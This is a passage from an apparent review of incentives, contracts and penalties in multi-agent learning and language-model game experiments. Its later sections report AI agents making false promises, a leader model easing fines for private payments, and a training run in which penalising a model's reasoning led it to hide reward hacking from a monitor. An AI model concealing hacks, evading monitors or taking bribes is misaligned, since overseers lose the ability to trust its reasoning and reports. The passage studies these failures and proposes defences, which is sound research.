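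A contract can look worthless to an agent that hasn't yet learned to play under it. If two agents sign a contract with the fine of 1.5 but both keep defecting, neither owes the other anything and each still gets 1, as it would without a contract. They then have no reason to sign, and without signing they never learn how the contract could benefit them.

Christoffersen and colleagues address this with a training method called Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA), which separates the two problems.

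1. The agents play under contracts drawn at random. Each agent's policy receives the terms of the current contract as an input, so one policy learns how to behave under many different contracts.
2. The agents then stop changing how they play and learn which contracts to propose and accept, now that their behaviour reflects what each contract is worth.

For each task, Christoffersen and colleagues chose a simple type of contract and left the agents to settle the amount.

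| Task | Payment under the contract |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | A defector pays the other agent |
| Public goods | An agent pays the others in proportion to what it withholds |
| Harvest | An agent that picks an apple where few others remain pays the others |
| Cleanup | The others pay an agent for the waste it clears |
| Traffic | An ambulance pays cars that let it go first |

In Cleanup and the traffic task, the contract rewards cooperation instead of fining defection. This suits Cleanup, where fines had not helped Hughes and colleagues' agents.

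The experiments compared MOCA with three alternatives. In separate training, selfish agents learned without contracts. In gifting, agents could also give some of their reward to others during play, unconditionally. In joint training, a single controller chose every agent's actions to maximise the total reward. MOCA generally produced higher welfare than separate training or gifting, and about as much as joint training. Joint training is a demanding benchmark in small games, but other methods can outperform it in large ones because the controller has to learn about every combination of actions.

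Gifting fails for much the same reason that independent learners don't punish. The giver loses reward immediately, and any benefit comes later. A contract makes the transfer of reward conditional from the start, so an agent has to cooperate before it receives the transfer.

Learners can sometimes make payments conditional without a contract. *History Matters* (2026) describes two independent Q-learners that take turns being able to help. Without payments, they learned to refuse. When they could transfer money and observe each other's balances, each learned to help at all ten of its turns in each 20-step episode, with agent B paying agent A one unit whenever it was A's turn. Observing the balances probably helped, since an agent could make its help depend on the money it had received. The setting is very simple, though, and the turns alternate regardless of what the agents do.

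The MOCA experiments show that agents can adopt a useful contract, but not that they can invent one. The researchers had already worked out that agents should be fined for picking the last apples in a patch and paid for clearing waste. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a learner does more of the design. The principal, an agent that wants another to act on its behalf, learns a series of contracts that pay for observable outcomes instead of actions. Such contracts can work where actions are hidden, as long as the outcomes are informative enough.

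Testing a candidate contract may require training a whole group of agents under it, so testing many contracts takes a lot of computation. In *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Molina Concha, Park and colleagues (2026) use Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model from the contracts tested so far to choose the next one. Their method aims for both feasibility and performance, and picks the tests that will reveal most about the best trade-offs between them. In social dilemmas, it found feasible contracts that substantially improved coordination and total reward.

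### Who keeps the gain

The theorem guarantees an efficient outcome but not a fair one. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation yields a total payoff 4 higher than mutual defection, and a proposer who can offer any contract can take almost all of that surplus. The payoffs then approach 5 for the proposer and 1 for the other player, a more unequal split than in the earlier extortion examples, where the victim got 1.8 or 1.2.

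Choosing the proposer at random in each game would give both agents an average of 3, though one would still do badly each time. Allowing only contracts that fine defection, as in MOCA's prisoner's dilemma, can also help, because the proposer can't charge a fee and both agents get 3. But in Cleanup, a proposer that eats apples could offer cleaners barely enough to make cleaning worthwhile.

Letting both agents propose is an imperfect solution because the guarantee of maximum welfare can then fail, as it does in an example given by Christoffersen and colleagues.

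More recent work studies how contracts divide the surplus. In *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (2026), one agent advises another, which acts. The adviser proposes a contract that gives it a fixed fraction of the acting agent's reward, and the acting agent decides at the start of each episode whether to accept. Both learn from their total rewards which contracts to propose or accept. The adviser can use these contracts to extract more of the surplus, though the model assumes that the adviser fully knows the other agent's rewards. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), an overview, describes 2025 work showing that when a designer imposes fairness constraints, proportional contracts can meet them among unequal agents and still achieve high welfare over repeated interactions.

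### Promises that need no consent

An agent might also promise a payment without asking anyone else to sign. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000; final version published 2005) studies what happens when all the agents can do this. In its model, the agents first simultaneously make binding promises to pay one another amounts that depend on what everyone does. Then they play the game with those payments included.

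One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma with a greed of 2 and a fear of 1. If each agent promises to pay the other 2 for cooperating, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the second stage. But the first agent can do better by instead promising to pay the second agent 1.1 for each of the two agents that cooperates.

| Outcome (first agent's payoff first) | No promises | Each promises 2 | First agent changes its promise |
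|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1.8, 2.2 |
| First agent defects alone | 4, −1 | 2, 1 | 2.9, 0.1 |
| Second agent defects alone | −1, 4 | 1, 2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| Both defect | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The first agent also promises to pay if it cooperates itself. This cancels part of what the second agent would have paid it, and so commits the first agent to defecting. The second agent then earns slightly more by cooperating. The first agent earns 2.9 instead of 2, while social welfare falls from 4 to 3.

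Jackson and Wilkie explain the failure with what they call a solo payoff, the most an agent could secure if it alone could make promises. In this game, an agent can promise to pay its partner just over 1 to cooperate and then defect, which gives it almost 3. Promises can't sustain an outcome in which either agent gets less than its solo payoff, and no outcome gives both agents 3 because their combined payoff is never more than 4. The only equilibria are inefficient ones in which agents choose their promises at random.

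The result depends on the payoffs. With the standard payoffs, the solo payoff is also 3, but mutual cooperation already gives each agent 3, so promises can sustain it, as Jackson and Wilkie find. Each agent can promise to pay 1 if it defects against a cooperator, in effect fining itself. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, therefore goes too far in stating that one-sided promises will not achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

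An agent's solo payoff in a prisoner's dilemma exceeds its payoff from mutual cooperation exactly when greed is larger than fear. Greed is what the agent gains by exploiting its partner, and fear is what it has to pay to keep the partner cooperating. The two are equal under the standard payoffs, so if defecting against a cooperator yielded 4.1 instead of 4, promises would no longer sustain cooperation.

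Promises can also lead to a worse outcome in a game that already had an efficient equilibrium. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives a variant of Chicken in which the best outcome is for the first driver to swerve and the second to go straight, which pays them 1 and 2 respectively. Suppose the first driver promises to pay the second 20 if that happens. The first driver would then lose too much by swerving when the second goes straight, so the second has to swerve instead. The first driver gets 2, the second gets nothing, and the promised 20 is never paid.

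A contract doesn't remove this danger if agents can still make separate promises afterwards. Jackson and Wilkie suggest a clause that forbids any further contracts between the same agents. Alternatively, the first contract could split the total payoff equally in every outcome, so both agents want the same thing and neither gains by manipulating the other.

### Vetoes and small steps

One repair is to give every agent a veto over the promises. Geffner and colleagues describe a version in which the agents make their promises and then vote. A single vote against cancels all the promises, and the agents play the original game. Geffner and colleagues show that, for any division of the maximum welfare that leaves every agent better off than in an equilibrium of the original game, this process has a subgame-perfect equilibrium that achieves it.

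This allows a much fairer outcome than the single-proposer theorem, but it assumes something different about voting. If an agent promises less than the agreed amount, both agents vote to cancel. Each is willing to because the other's vote would cancel the promises anyway. An agent that thought its own vote was decisive would accept any small improvement, so the agent making the promise could again keep most of the gain.

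Geffner and colleagues consider such a veto unrealistic in many settings because it lets one agent cancel another's binding promise. Their main proposal instead limits the size of each promise.

1. In each round, every agent can promise payments to the others, or promise to destroy some of its own reward, up to a small cap for each outcome.
2. The promises become public and binding.
3. The agents vote on whether to hold another round. If anyone votes to stop, they play the game with all the promises made so far.

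In Jackson and Wilkie's prisoner's dilemma with a cap of 0.5, each agent can promise in every round to destroy another 0.5 of its own reward if it defects against a cooperator. After five rounds, a lone defector would get 1.5 instead of 4, so mutual cooperation, at 2 each, is an equilibrium. If either agent departs from the plan, the other votes to stop and both defect. The manipulation in the table no longer works, because the first agent would have to promise more than 1 in a single round to make its partner cooperate. After a promise of at most 0.5, mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so the threat to return to it is credible.

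The agents can also use small steps to divide a surplus. In another example from Geffner and colleagues, the agents start at an equilibrium worth 0 to each, and a better outcome would give the first agent 10 and the second −3. The first agent promises to pay the second 1 in each of six rounds, which brings their payoffs to 4 and 3. If it stopped paying early, both agents would go back to 0.

Their theorem covers any game with a finite number of actions, as long as the starting equilibrium doesn't vanish when the payoffs change slightly. If the cap is small enough, the agents can reach any division of the maximum welfare that gives each of them more than the starting equilibrium did. The number of rounds is inversely proportional to the cap.

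Having agents take turns making offers may also help. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that two agents who do this have more efficient equilibria, of a certain type, than agents who make their offers simultaneously. Jackson and Wilkie had argued that timing makes little difference as long as each agent can respond to the other's offers.

These results show that good equilibria exist, but not that learners will find them. Geffner and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that agents with aligned incentives tend to avoid inefficient outcomes. They also suggest a default division of the surplus for agents that can't agree on one. An independent learner would still face a hard problem, because each small promise brings a reward only many rounds later, and only if its partner has learned to follow the same plan.

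### Making sure the fine is paid

In Christoffersen and colleagues' model, an agent can't break a contract, because the environment transfers the reward automatically. Without enforcement, a defector in the standard prisoner's dilemma would rather keep its full payoff of 4 than pay a fine of 1.5. Enforcement doesn't have to be perfect, though, because the fine still deters defection if the defector has to pay it more than two-thirds of the time.

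An agent may also be unable to pay a fine, because code can transfer only what the agent has. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) therefore gave a score of zero to any language-model agent that couldn't deliver what its contract required. A deposit avoids the problem by taking the money before play begins.

Jackson and Wilkie found that a third party holding such deposits can also overcome the failure of one-sided promises. With two agents, if one promises to pay a large sum M should it defect, the other can cancel the commitment by promising to pay M back. With three agents, the first can promise M to each of the others. To cancel that commitment, one of them would have to pay back 2M but would receive only M. The third agent's presence is enough to make mutual cooperation sustainable in any prisoner's dilemma, even when greed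 is larger than fear and the third agent takes no action in the game itself.

This protection works only if the third party acts independently. If it sides with one of the agents, the two can jointly return the 2M and undo the commitment.

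## How language-model agents respond to penalties

A language-model agent usually learns about a penalty from its prompt, which describes the game, the payoffs and any fine. An independent learner changes its behaviour only after it has been fined, often many times, but a language model can work out the consequences before it acts and cooperate from the first round. Most experiments don't train the model on the game, although Piche and colleagues did. Without such training, a fine affects an agent's later choices only if later prompts reflect it.

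A language-model agent's response to a penalty depends on how well the model understands the rules and on the goal in its prompt. Habits from its earlier training may also lead it to cooperate, or to avoid punishing anyone, whatever the payoffs.

### Four mechanisms in one benchmark

The broadest comparison is *CoopEval*, a benchmark by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. The prompt told each model to maximise its own points. The models played four dilemmas:

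- the prisoner's dilemma
- a public goods game with three players, in which the pot grows by half
- the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, both sellers receive the lower one, but the cheaper seller gets 2 extra and the other loses 2. Each gains by slightly undercutting the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns

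Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four mechanisms. Under repetition, an agent kept the same partner, saw the last three rounds and was told there was an 80 per cent chance of another round. Under reputation, it met new partners each round and saw their recent records. A fuller version also showed how those partners' earlier partners had behaved. The third mechanism was contracts, which again took effect only if everyone accepted them.

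The fourth mechanism, mediation, lets agents hand their decision to a third party whose plan is public. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. With the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs, an agent then gets the following:

| Own choice | Other delegates | Other defects | Other cooperates without delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
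| Delegate | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Defect | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Cooperate without delegating | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other agent delegates too. Much like grim trigger, the mediator stops cooperating with a defector, but it does so in the same round, so the defector never exploits anyone.

Agents had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed a mediator or contract, all of them voted on the proposals, and each then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator or accept the winning contract.

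In theory, all four mechanisms can sustain full cooperation in these games. Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be a subgame-perfect equilibrium, though under repetition and the fuller version of reputation, another round must be likely enough. Their result for the simpler version of reputation is weaker. But mutual defection also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. For example, an agent that expects its partner to defect without delegating gains nothing by delegating.

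### Results with and without the mechanisms

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved. A score of 0 per cent means they earned what they would have if everyone had defected, and 100 per cent means they earned as much as if everyone had cooperated. The figures for individual games are calculated from the published average payoffs.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
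|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation, simpler version | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, fuller version | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Contracts had their largest advantage in the public goods game, where they can charge a defector without hurting the rest of the group. In the trust game, which has only two players, repetition did better than contracts.

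Reputation did badly partly because agents gained little from a good record. Agents defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a partner that had defected in the last round, but they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, the models other than Gemini defected in 50 to 100 per cent of first rounds, so many agents had a bad record from the start. The fuller version of reputation, which gives longer histories, should help an agent tell a defector from a cooperator that was punishing one, but it lowered cooperation, perhaps because the models had trouble using the extra information.

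Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned the most. Without a mechanism, the gain from cooperation fell from 7 to 2 per cent, because the more cooperative models died out. Under repetition, mediation and contracts, it rose to between 99 and 100 per cent. The models did not learn during the simulation. Users moved to the models that did well against one another, and under these mechanisms those models cooperated. This is encouraging for designers, because competition between models would strengthen these mechanisms, even though it makes the dilemma worse without them.

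In the original mixed population, contracts also moved reward between models. Gemini without reasoning earned 114 per cent of the gain it would have had from full cooperation, while Claude earned 56 per cent. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 it would have earned if everyone had defected, although its results varied widely. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

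### Choosing a group with sanctions

Unlike *CoopEval*, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) let agents give up some of their own payoff to punish one another. It also let them avoid this option. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds of three steps each.

1. Each agent joined either a group with sanctions or a group without them.
2. It received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. The group's pot grew by 60 per cent, and its members shared it equally.
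3. Each agent in the group with sanctions had another 20 tokens to keep or spend. A token spent on a reward gave another agent 1 token, and a token spent on punishment took away 3.

If all seven agents join the same group, each gets back about 0.23 of every token it contributes, so an agent gains about 15.4 tokens by contributing nothing. The other six can deter this by spending one token each on punishment, which costs the free-rider 18 tokens.

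The human figures below come from an earlier experiment with a similar design. The human share in the group with sanctions is from the final rounds.

| Players | Average contribution | Share in the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 |
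| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

The bottom five rows show reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They contributed less than the other models, and some often free-rode. In one example, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff because its group had no way to enforce cooperation. The results for o1-preview and the high setting of o3-mini each come from a single run, and the other results each come from five.

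People punished more than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. GPT-4o never punished, yet its agents earned more on average than those of any other model. o3-mini on its high setting punished the most relative to how much it rewarded, and it earned the least, about 37 tokens a round, which is less than the 40 it would have earned if every agent had free ridden. The models that cooperated well therefore probably did so because they were already inclined to contribute, rather than to avoid punishment.

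Later results complicate the contrast between reasoning and other models. In *CoopEval*, Gemini without reasoning and Qwen3-30B also defected when there was no mechanism. But Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did not give the agents an explicit goal, whereas *CoopEval* told them to maximise their points. GPT-4o, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues never classed as a free-rider, free-rode about 80 per cent of the time in *CoopEval*'s public goods game without a mechanism. The instructions may explain part of this difference, although the games also differ.

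### When punishment lowers contributions

In the working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested whether punishment raises contributions in language models as it does in people. Six models from one family, Qwen 2.5, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, played the public goods game that Herrmann and colleagues had used with people.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Change | Extra punishment received per extra token contributed |
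|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

The option to punish raised people's final contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens, but slightly lowered those of language-model agents at every model size.

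Three of the models punished generous players more than free-riders. Teo found almost no link between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next, which suggests that the agents weren't acting in revenge, as people who punish cooperators sometimes do. Two of the three models targeted the highest contributors in the first round, before any agent had been punished. Only the largest model clearly punished low contributors more than high ones.

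Teo cautions that the tendency to punish generous players changes direction between model sizes and varies with the wording of the prompt, so the finding needs replication. Teo also notes that the program that read the agents' answers recorded unreadable ones as no punishment, so the true amount of punishment may have been higher.

The comparison with people has other problems. Without punishment, people's contributions had fallen to 3 tokens, while the models were still contributing between 8 and 16. No model could have increased its contributions as much as people did, even by contributing everything. None of the published prompts for the contribution decision mentions punishment either, so the agents may not have known, when deciding how much to contribute, that others could punish them. If so, the experiment would show how they reacted to losing tokens but not how they responded to the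 threat of punishment.

Other evidence suggests that language models can respond to threats and that punishment sometimes helps them cooperate. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) cites one simulation in which harsher perceived penalties reduced crime in single decisions, and another in which costly punishment helped one model's population sustain cooperation over generations.

### Rules that agents write for themselves

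*Internal vs. External* compared rules that agents adopted by discussion with rules found by an evolutionary search. All the agents used GPT-OSS-120B. In the public goods game, six agents received 10 tokens in each of 40 rounds, and the pot grew by half. An agent could spend up to 3 tokens to punish another agent, which lost three times the amount spent. Every ten rounds, an overseer eliminated the poorest agent.

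Agents in the discussion condition started with no rules. Every ten rounds, each could propose up to two changes, and they adopted changes by majority vote. In the other condition, a language model wrote and revised sets of rules before play, keeping the ones that scored well in simulations. The rules in the best set were that agents should contribute all 10 tokens every round, announce that they would do so, and spend one token punishing a player that had contributed less.

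None of the 30 discussion groups proposed costly peer punishment, but only ten of them played the public goods game. Another ten played a trading game with no punishing action, and the rest were in a grid world where they could attack or steal. All but one of the 30 groups adopted administrative penalties, such as a smaller share of resources for agents that contributed too little, so they were not opposed to penalties in general. The rules depended on someone else to enforce them, but nobody did. The agents only read the rules and decided whether to comply.

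The evolved rules did better in the public goods game, scoring 0.472 on a measure that combines wealth, survival and conflict, compared with 0.376 for discussion and 0.336 for no rules. The paper attributes much of this advantage to punishment. However, its appendix measures conflict by the tokens spent on punishment, and reports a conflict score of zero in every run. The agents therefore seem to have contributed without punishing anyone. The threat of punishment may have deterred free riding, or the agents may have just obeyed the instruction to contribute 10. Running the same rules without the punishment clause would separate these explanations.

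The evolved rules also failed when the payoffs changed. In one test, the pot shrank by a quarter instead of growing, so every token contributed made the group poorer. Withholding was no longer defection, but the rules still required agents to contribute and to punish those who didn't. The evolved rules scored 0.477, below both discussion (0.536) and no rules (0.513). Agents that wrote their own rules could see the new payoffs and adapt to them.

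### Managers who can punish

Giving one agent the job of punishing avoids second-order free riding. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, tested this with six models in groups of five agents. Each agent received 20 tokens a round, and each token contributed returned 0.32 to every agent. A manager saw what each agent had contributed and could spend up to 10 tokens on punishment and 10 on rewards. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from an agent, and each token spent on rewards gave an agent 3. The manager was either permanent, elected every five rounds, or rotated each round.

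An agent gains 13.6 by withholding all its tokens, and the manager can deter this by spending five tokens to take 15 from the agent. The manager's budget is therefore enough to deter two full free-riders at once. The manager pays for penalties from its own earnings, but it gets back 6.4 a round if a free-rider starts contributing everything.

Seyedin and colleagues report that Grok 3's cooperation rate rose from 16 to 100 per cent once it had a manager, and Qwen Plus's rose from 0 to between 56 and 76 per cent. They counted any contribution above zero as cooperation. Qwen Plus kept making false promises about how much it would contribute.

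These comparisons overstate the effect of punishment because only the groups with managers could send messages. A separate experiment measured the effect of messages alone.

| Model | No messages, no manager | Messages, no manager | Messages and a manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 16% (4.5% in a second set of runs) | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen Plus | 0% | 62% | 56–76% |

Messages account for most of the increase in both models. Cleaner evidence comes from groups that mixed five of the six models and could send messages throughout. With an elected manager, these groups cooperated 99 to 100 per cent of the time. Without one, cooperation fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mixture that included Qwen, but by only half a point in the one that didn't. This suggests that a manager helps most when some agents are inclined to defect, but it doesn't show whether punishment, rewards or the elections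 caused the effect.

The choice of manager mattered less than the choice of workers. Qwen agents cooperated 91 to 95 per cent of the time under managers from three other models, and Claude and Grok agents always cooperated, even under a Qwen manager. The manager could still affect how much agents contributed. Claude agents gave 10 tokens under a Qwen manager and almost 20 under a Claude or Grok manager.

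Elections rarely replaced a manager. Groups whose agents all used the same model re-elected the incumbent in all 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced it in only 4 of 48. The challengers usually split the opposing vote. Elections would therefore offer little protection against a manager that punished the wrong agents. All these figures come from small numbers of runs, and Seyedin and colleagues warn against reading much into differences of a few percentage points.

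### Newer models as enforcers

Most of these experiments used models released in 2024 and 2025. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran theirs between January and March 2025, so their results are weak evidence about current reasoning models.

In *When Transparency Backfires* (November 2026), Baltaji and Varshney tested newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, in 4,320 games. In each game, five agents played 15 rounds of a public goods game with 10 points each per round, and one of them led the group throughout. The leader could fine the others at no expense to itself, up to a limit that reset every round. In some games, agents could also send the leader private payments.

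Claude Haiku leaders rarely received offers of payment but still set fines badly, and reduced the group's gains from cooperation. The fines were destroyed, so the group's total earnings were

total endowment + (r − 1) × total contributions − total fines

where r is the amount that each point contributed returns to the whole group. In the least productive version, r was 1.5, so a contributed point added only half a point to the group's earnings. A fine of 1 point was then worthwhile only if it led agents to contribute at least 2 more points, in that round or later. In the most productive version, r was 3.5 and an extra 0.4 points was enough. A leader can therefore leave the group poorer even if it fines only free-riders and succeeds in making them contribute more.

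GPT-5.6 Luna leaders had a different weakness. They fined free-riders less if offered a payment, even when their instructions put the group's earnings first. Both models are newer than those in the other experiments, yet neither enforced cooperation reliably.

### Why contracts work better than peer punishment

Contracts and mediation produced high cooperation in *CoopEval*, while language models seldom used peer punishment well. No experiment described so far compared contracts and peer punishment with the same models in the same game. The closest comparison is a study of an 18-agent marketplace, cited in *Guardrails Between Agents*, in which a mediator that guaranteed both sides of a trade outperformed costly sanctions.

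One possible explanation is that contracts simplify each agent's decision. Writing a good contract is difficult, but only one agent has to succeed. In *CoopEval*'s public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts would have made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. Once such a contract is in force, an agent only has to compare its payoffs, whereas an agent deciding whether to punish has to predict how the target will behave in later rounds and whether someone else will punish it first. But two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, still struggled with Stag Hunt when they could use contracts, although the game has a cooperative equilibrium even without them.

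The cost of punishing must also matter, since a model told to maximise its own points has good reason to leave punishment to others. But cost can't explain everything. In the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, the models preferred rewards to punishments even though both cost the giver the same. The Claude Haiku leaders could impose fines at no cost and still set them badly.

Teo described the same sanction as a punishment, a deduction, a fee or points, and no label consistently raised or lowered contributions, so the word "punishment" doesn't seem to explain how agents respond. Other details of a prompt can have large effects. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found that swapping the order of two actions reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. A result from one prompt may therefore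 not hold for another that describes the same game.

Training may explain the preference for rewards. Developers train these models to be helpful and agreeable, which could make them reluctant to harm another agent even when doing so would benefit the group. Teo found that versions trained to follow instructions initially contributed more than versions without that training, but did not test whether the training also affected punishment.

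The most likely explanation is that the environment enforces a contract automatically, so the agents don't have to punish anyone after signing it. Researchers could test this by giving the same models the same fine in two versions of a game, one where the environment imposes it automatically and one where the agents must choose to impose it.

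## Evasion, exploitation and collusion under penalties

An agent can keep defecting despite a fine by hiding what it does, changing its identity, getting the enforcer to charge less, or paying the fine. Agents that cooperate with each other can still harm outsiders, as sellers do when they collude to keep prices high.

### Hiding defection

A fine gives an agent more reason to avoid detection. Suppose an agent in the standard prisoner's dilemma faces a monitor that catches 90 per cent of open defections. The agent can disguise its defection, which lowers its payoff by 0.5 a round, and the monitor then catches only 10 per cent. The table shows the agent's average gain from defecting instead of cooperating.

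| Fine | Gain from open defection | Gain from disguised defection | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Defect openly |
| 1.5 | −0.35 | 0.35 | Defect in disguise |
| 4 | −2.6 | 0.1 | Defect in disguise |
| 6 | −4.4 | −0.1 | Cooperate |

Any fine between about 0.63 and 5 leads the agent to disguise its defection. A fine of 1.5 would look like a success to someone who sees only the monitor's records, because recorded defections would fall from nine rounds in ten to one in ten, but the agent would still defect in every round. If the monitor caught 30 per cent of disguised defections, a fine of 1.7 would be enough to make the agent cooperate.

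Google found a similar effect in a small training run for a language model that it never released. The run involved reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting flaws in how its work is graded. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, the model's use of hacking-related terms fell by 61 per cent, but features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of hacks also rose by about 26 per cent, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

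In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the other run.

The run involved a single model and its grader, so it doesn't show how agents behave in a social dilemma. But a group of learning agents could face the same problem, because training reduces whatever triggers the penalty. If an agent can change the evidence more easily than its behaviour, it may learn to change only the evidence. In the Cleanup variant that Vinitsky and colleagues used, for example, an agent's colour showed what it had last cleaned, so a free-rider could learn to clean briefly whenever another agent came close enough to punish it.

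One defence is to base penalties on only part of the evidence. For this reason, Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A designer of a multi-agent system could run two detectors, one that triggers fines and one that only measures defection. If their results start to diverge, the agents may be learning to evade the one that triggers fines.

This defence is incomplete, because agents can learn concealment even when penalties apply only to their actions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, cites work from the same year in which penalties on a model's final actions also led it to conceal reward hacking in its reasoning, and this concealment carried over to new tasks. Concealment is not inevitable, though, since the exploiter that Clifton and Riché built to evade their statistical test ended up cooperating.

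### Changing identity

A punished agent may be able to start again under a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this in a large population whose members are randomly paired each round to play a prisoner's dilemma. Both players get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. After each round, newcomers replace a fixed fraction of the players. Everyone can see the full history of each name, but nobody can tell a newcomer from an old player with a new name.

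If names are permanent, the following rule sustains full cooperation. Players defect for one round against anyone who broke the rule in the previous round, and cooperate with everyone else. An offender gains 1 and then loses 2 in the next round if it is still playing, so offending brings no expected net gain as long as at most half the players leave each round. If players can change names freely, an offender can keep the 1 and avoid the loss by taking a new name.

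In theory, grim trigger sustains cooperation even when players can change names freely, if everyone responds to any defection by defecting permanently. But a single mistake or malicious player would then end all cooperation.

A more robust solution is for veterans to defect against newcomers, who cooperate anyway and get −1 instead of 1. A veteran that defects against another veteran and changes its name would have to go through this again as a newcomer, so it does better by keeping its name and cooperating. Friedman and Resnick proved that when players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium in a large population can sustain significantly more cooperation than this one.

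Honest newcomers bear the loss. If a tenth of the players are new each round, 18 per cent of matches pair a newcomer with a veteran. Each of those matches yields a total payoff of 1 instead of 2, so social welfare is about 9 per cent lower than under full cooperation.

Language-model agents may favour newcomers rather than penalise them. In *CoopEval*, they cooperated more with partners that had no record than with partners that had just cooperated. If agents there could have changed their names, even a cooperator would have had a reason to do so, since a new name would have erased its record.

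An agent can also avoid a fine that it has to pay later by abandoning the identity it was fined under. An entry fee solves this if it exceeds what an agent could gain by defecting and starting again, but it excludes honest participants who can't afford it. A refundable deposit would have the same drawback.

Friedman and Resnick propose "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers as an alternative. An issuer gives each person exactly one certificate per community, using encryption so that the certificate doesn't reveal who the person is. Members can then stay anonymous but can't get rid of a bad record. For software agents, the issuer would probably have to limit certificates by owner, since one owner can run thousands of copies of an agent.

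### Manipulating whoever sets the incentives

If a planner adjusts its payments to what an agent does, the agent can gain by defecting for a while. Suppose an agent's partner always cooperates, so the agent gets 4 by defecting and 3 plus the planner's reward by cooperating. The planner raises the reward it offers by 0.1 after every defection and leaves it unchanged once the agent cooperates.

A short-sighted agent accepts when the offer reaches 1.1 and earns 4.1 a round from then on. An agent that holds out for nine more rounds earns 4 in each, which is 0.9 less in total. It then accepts an offer of 2 and earns 5 a round, so it makes up the difference in one round.

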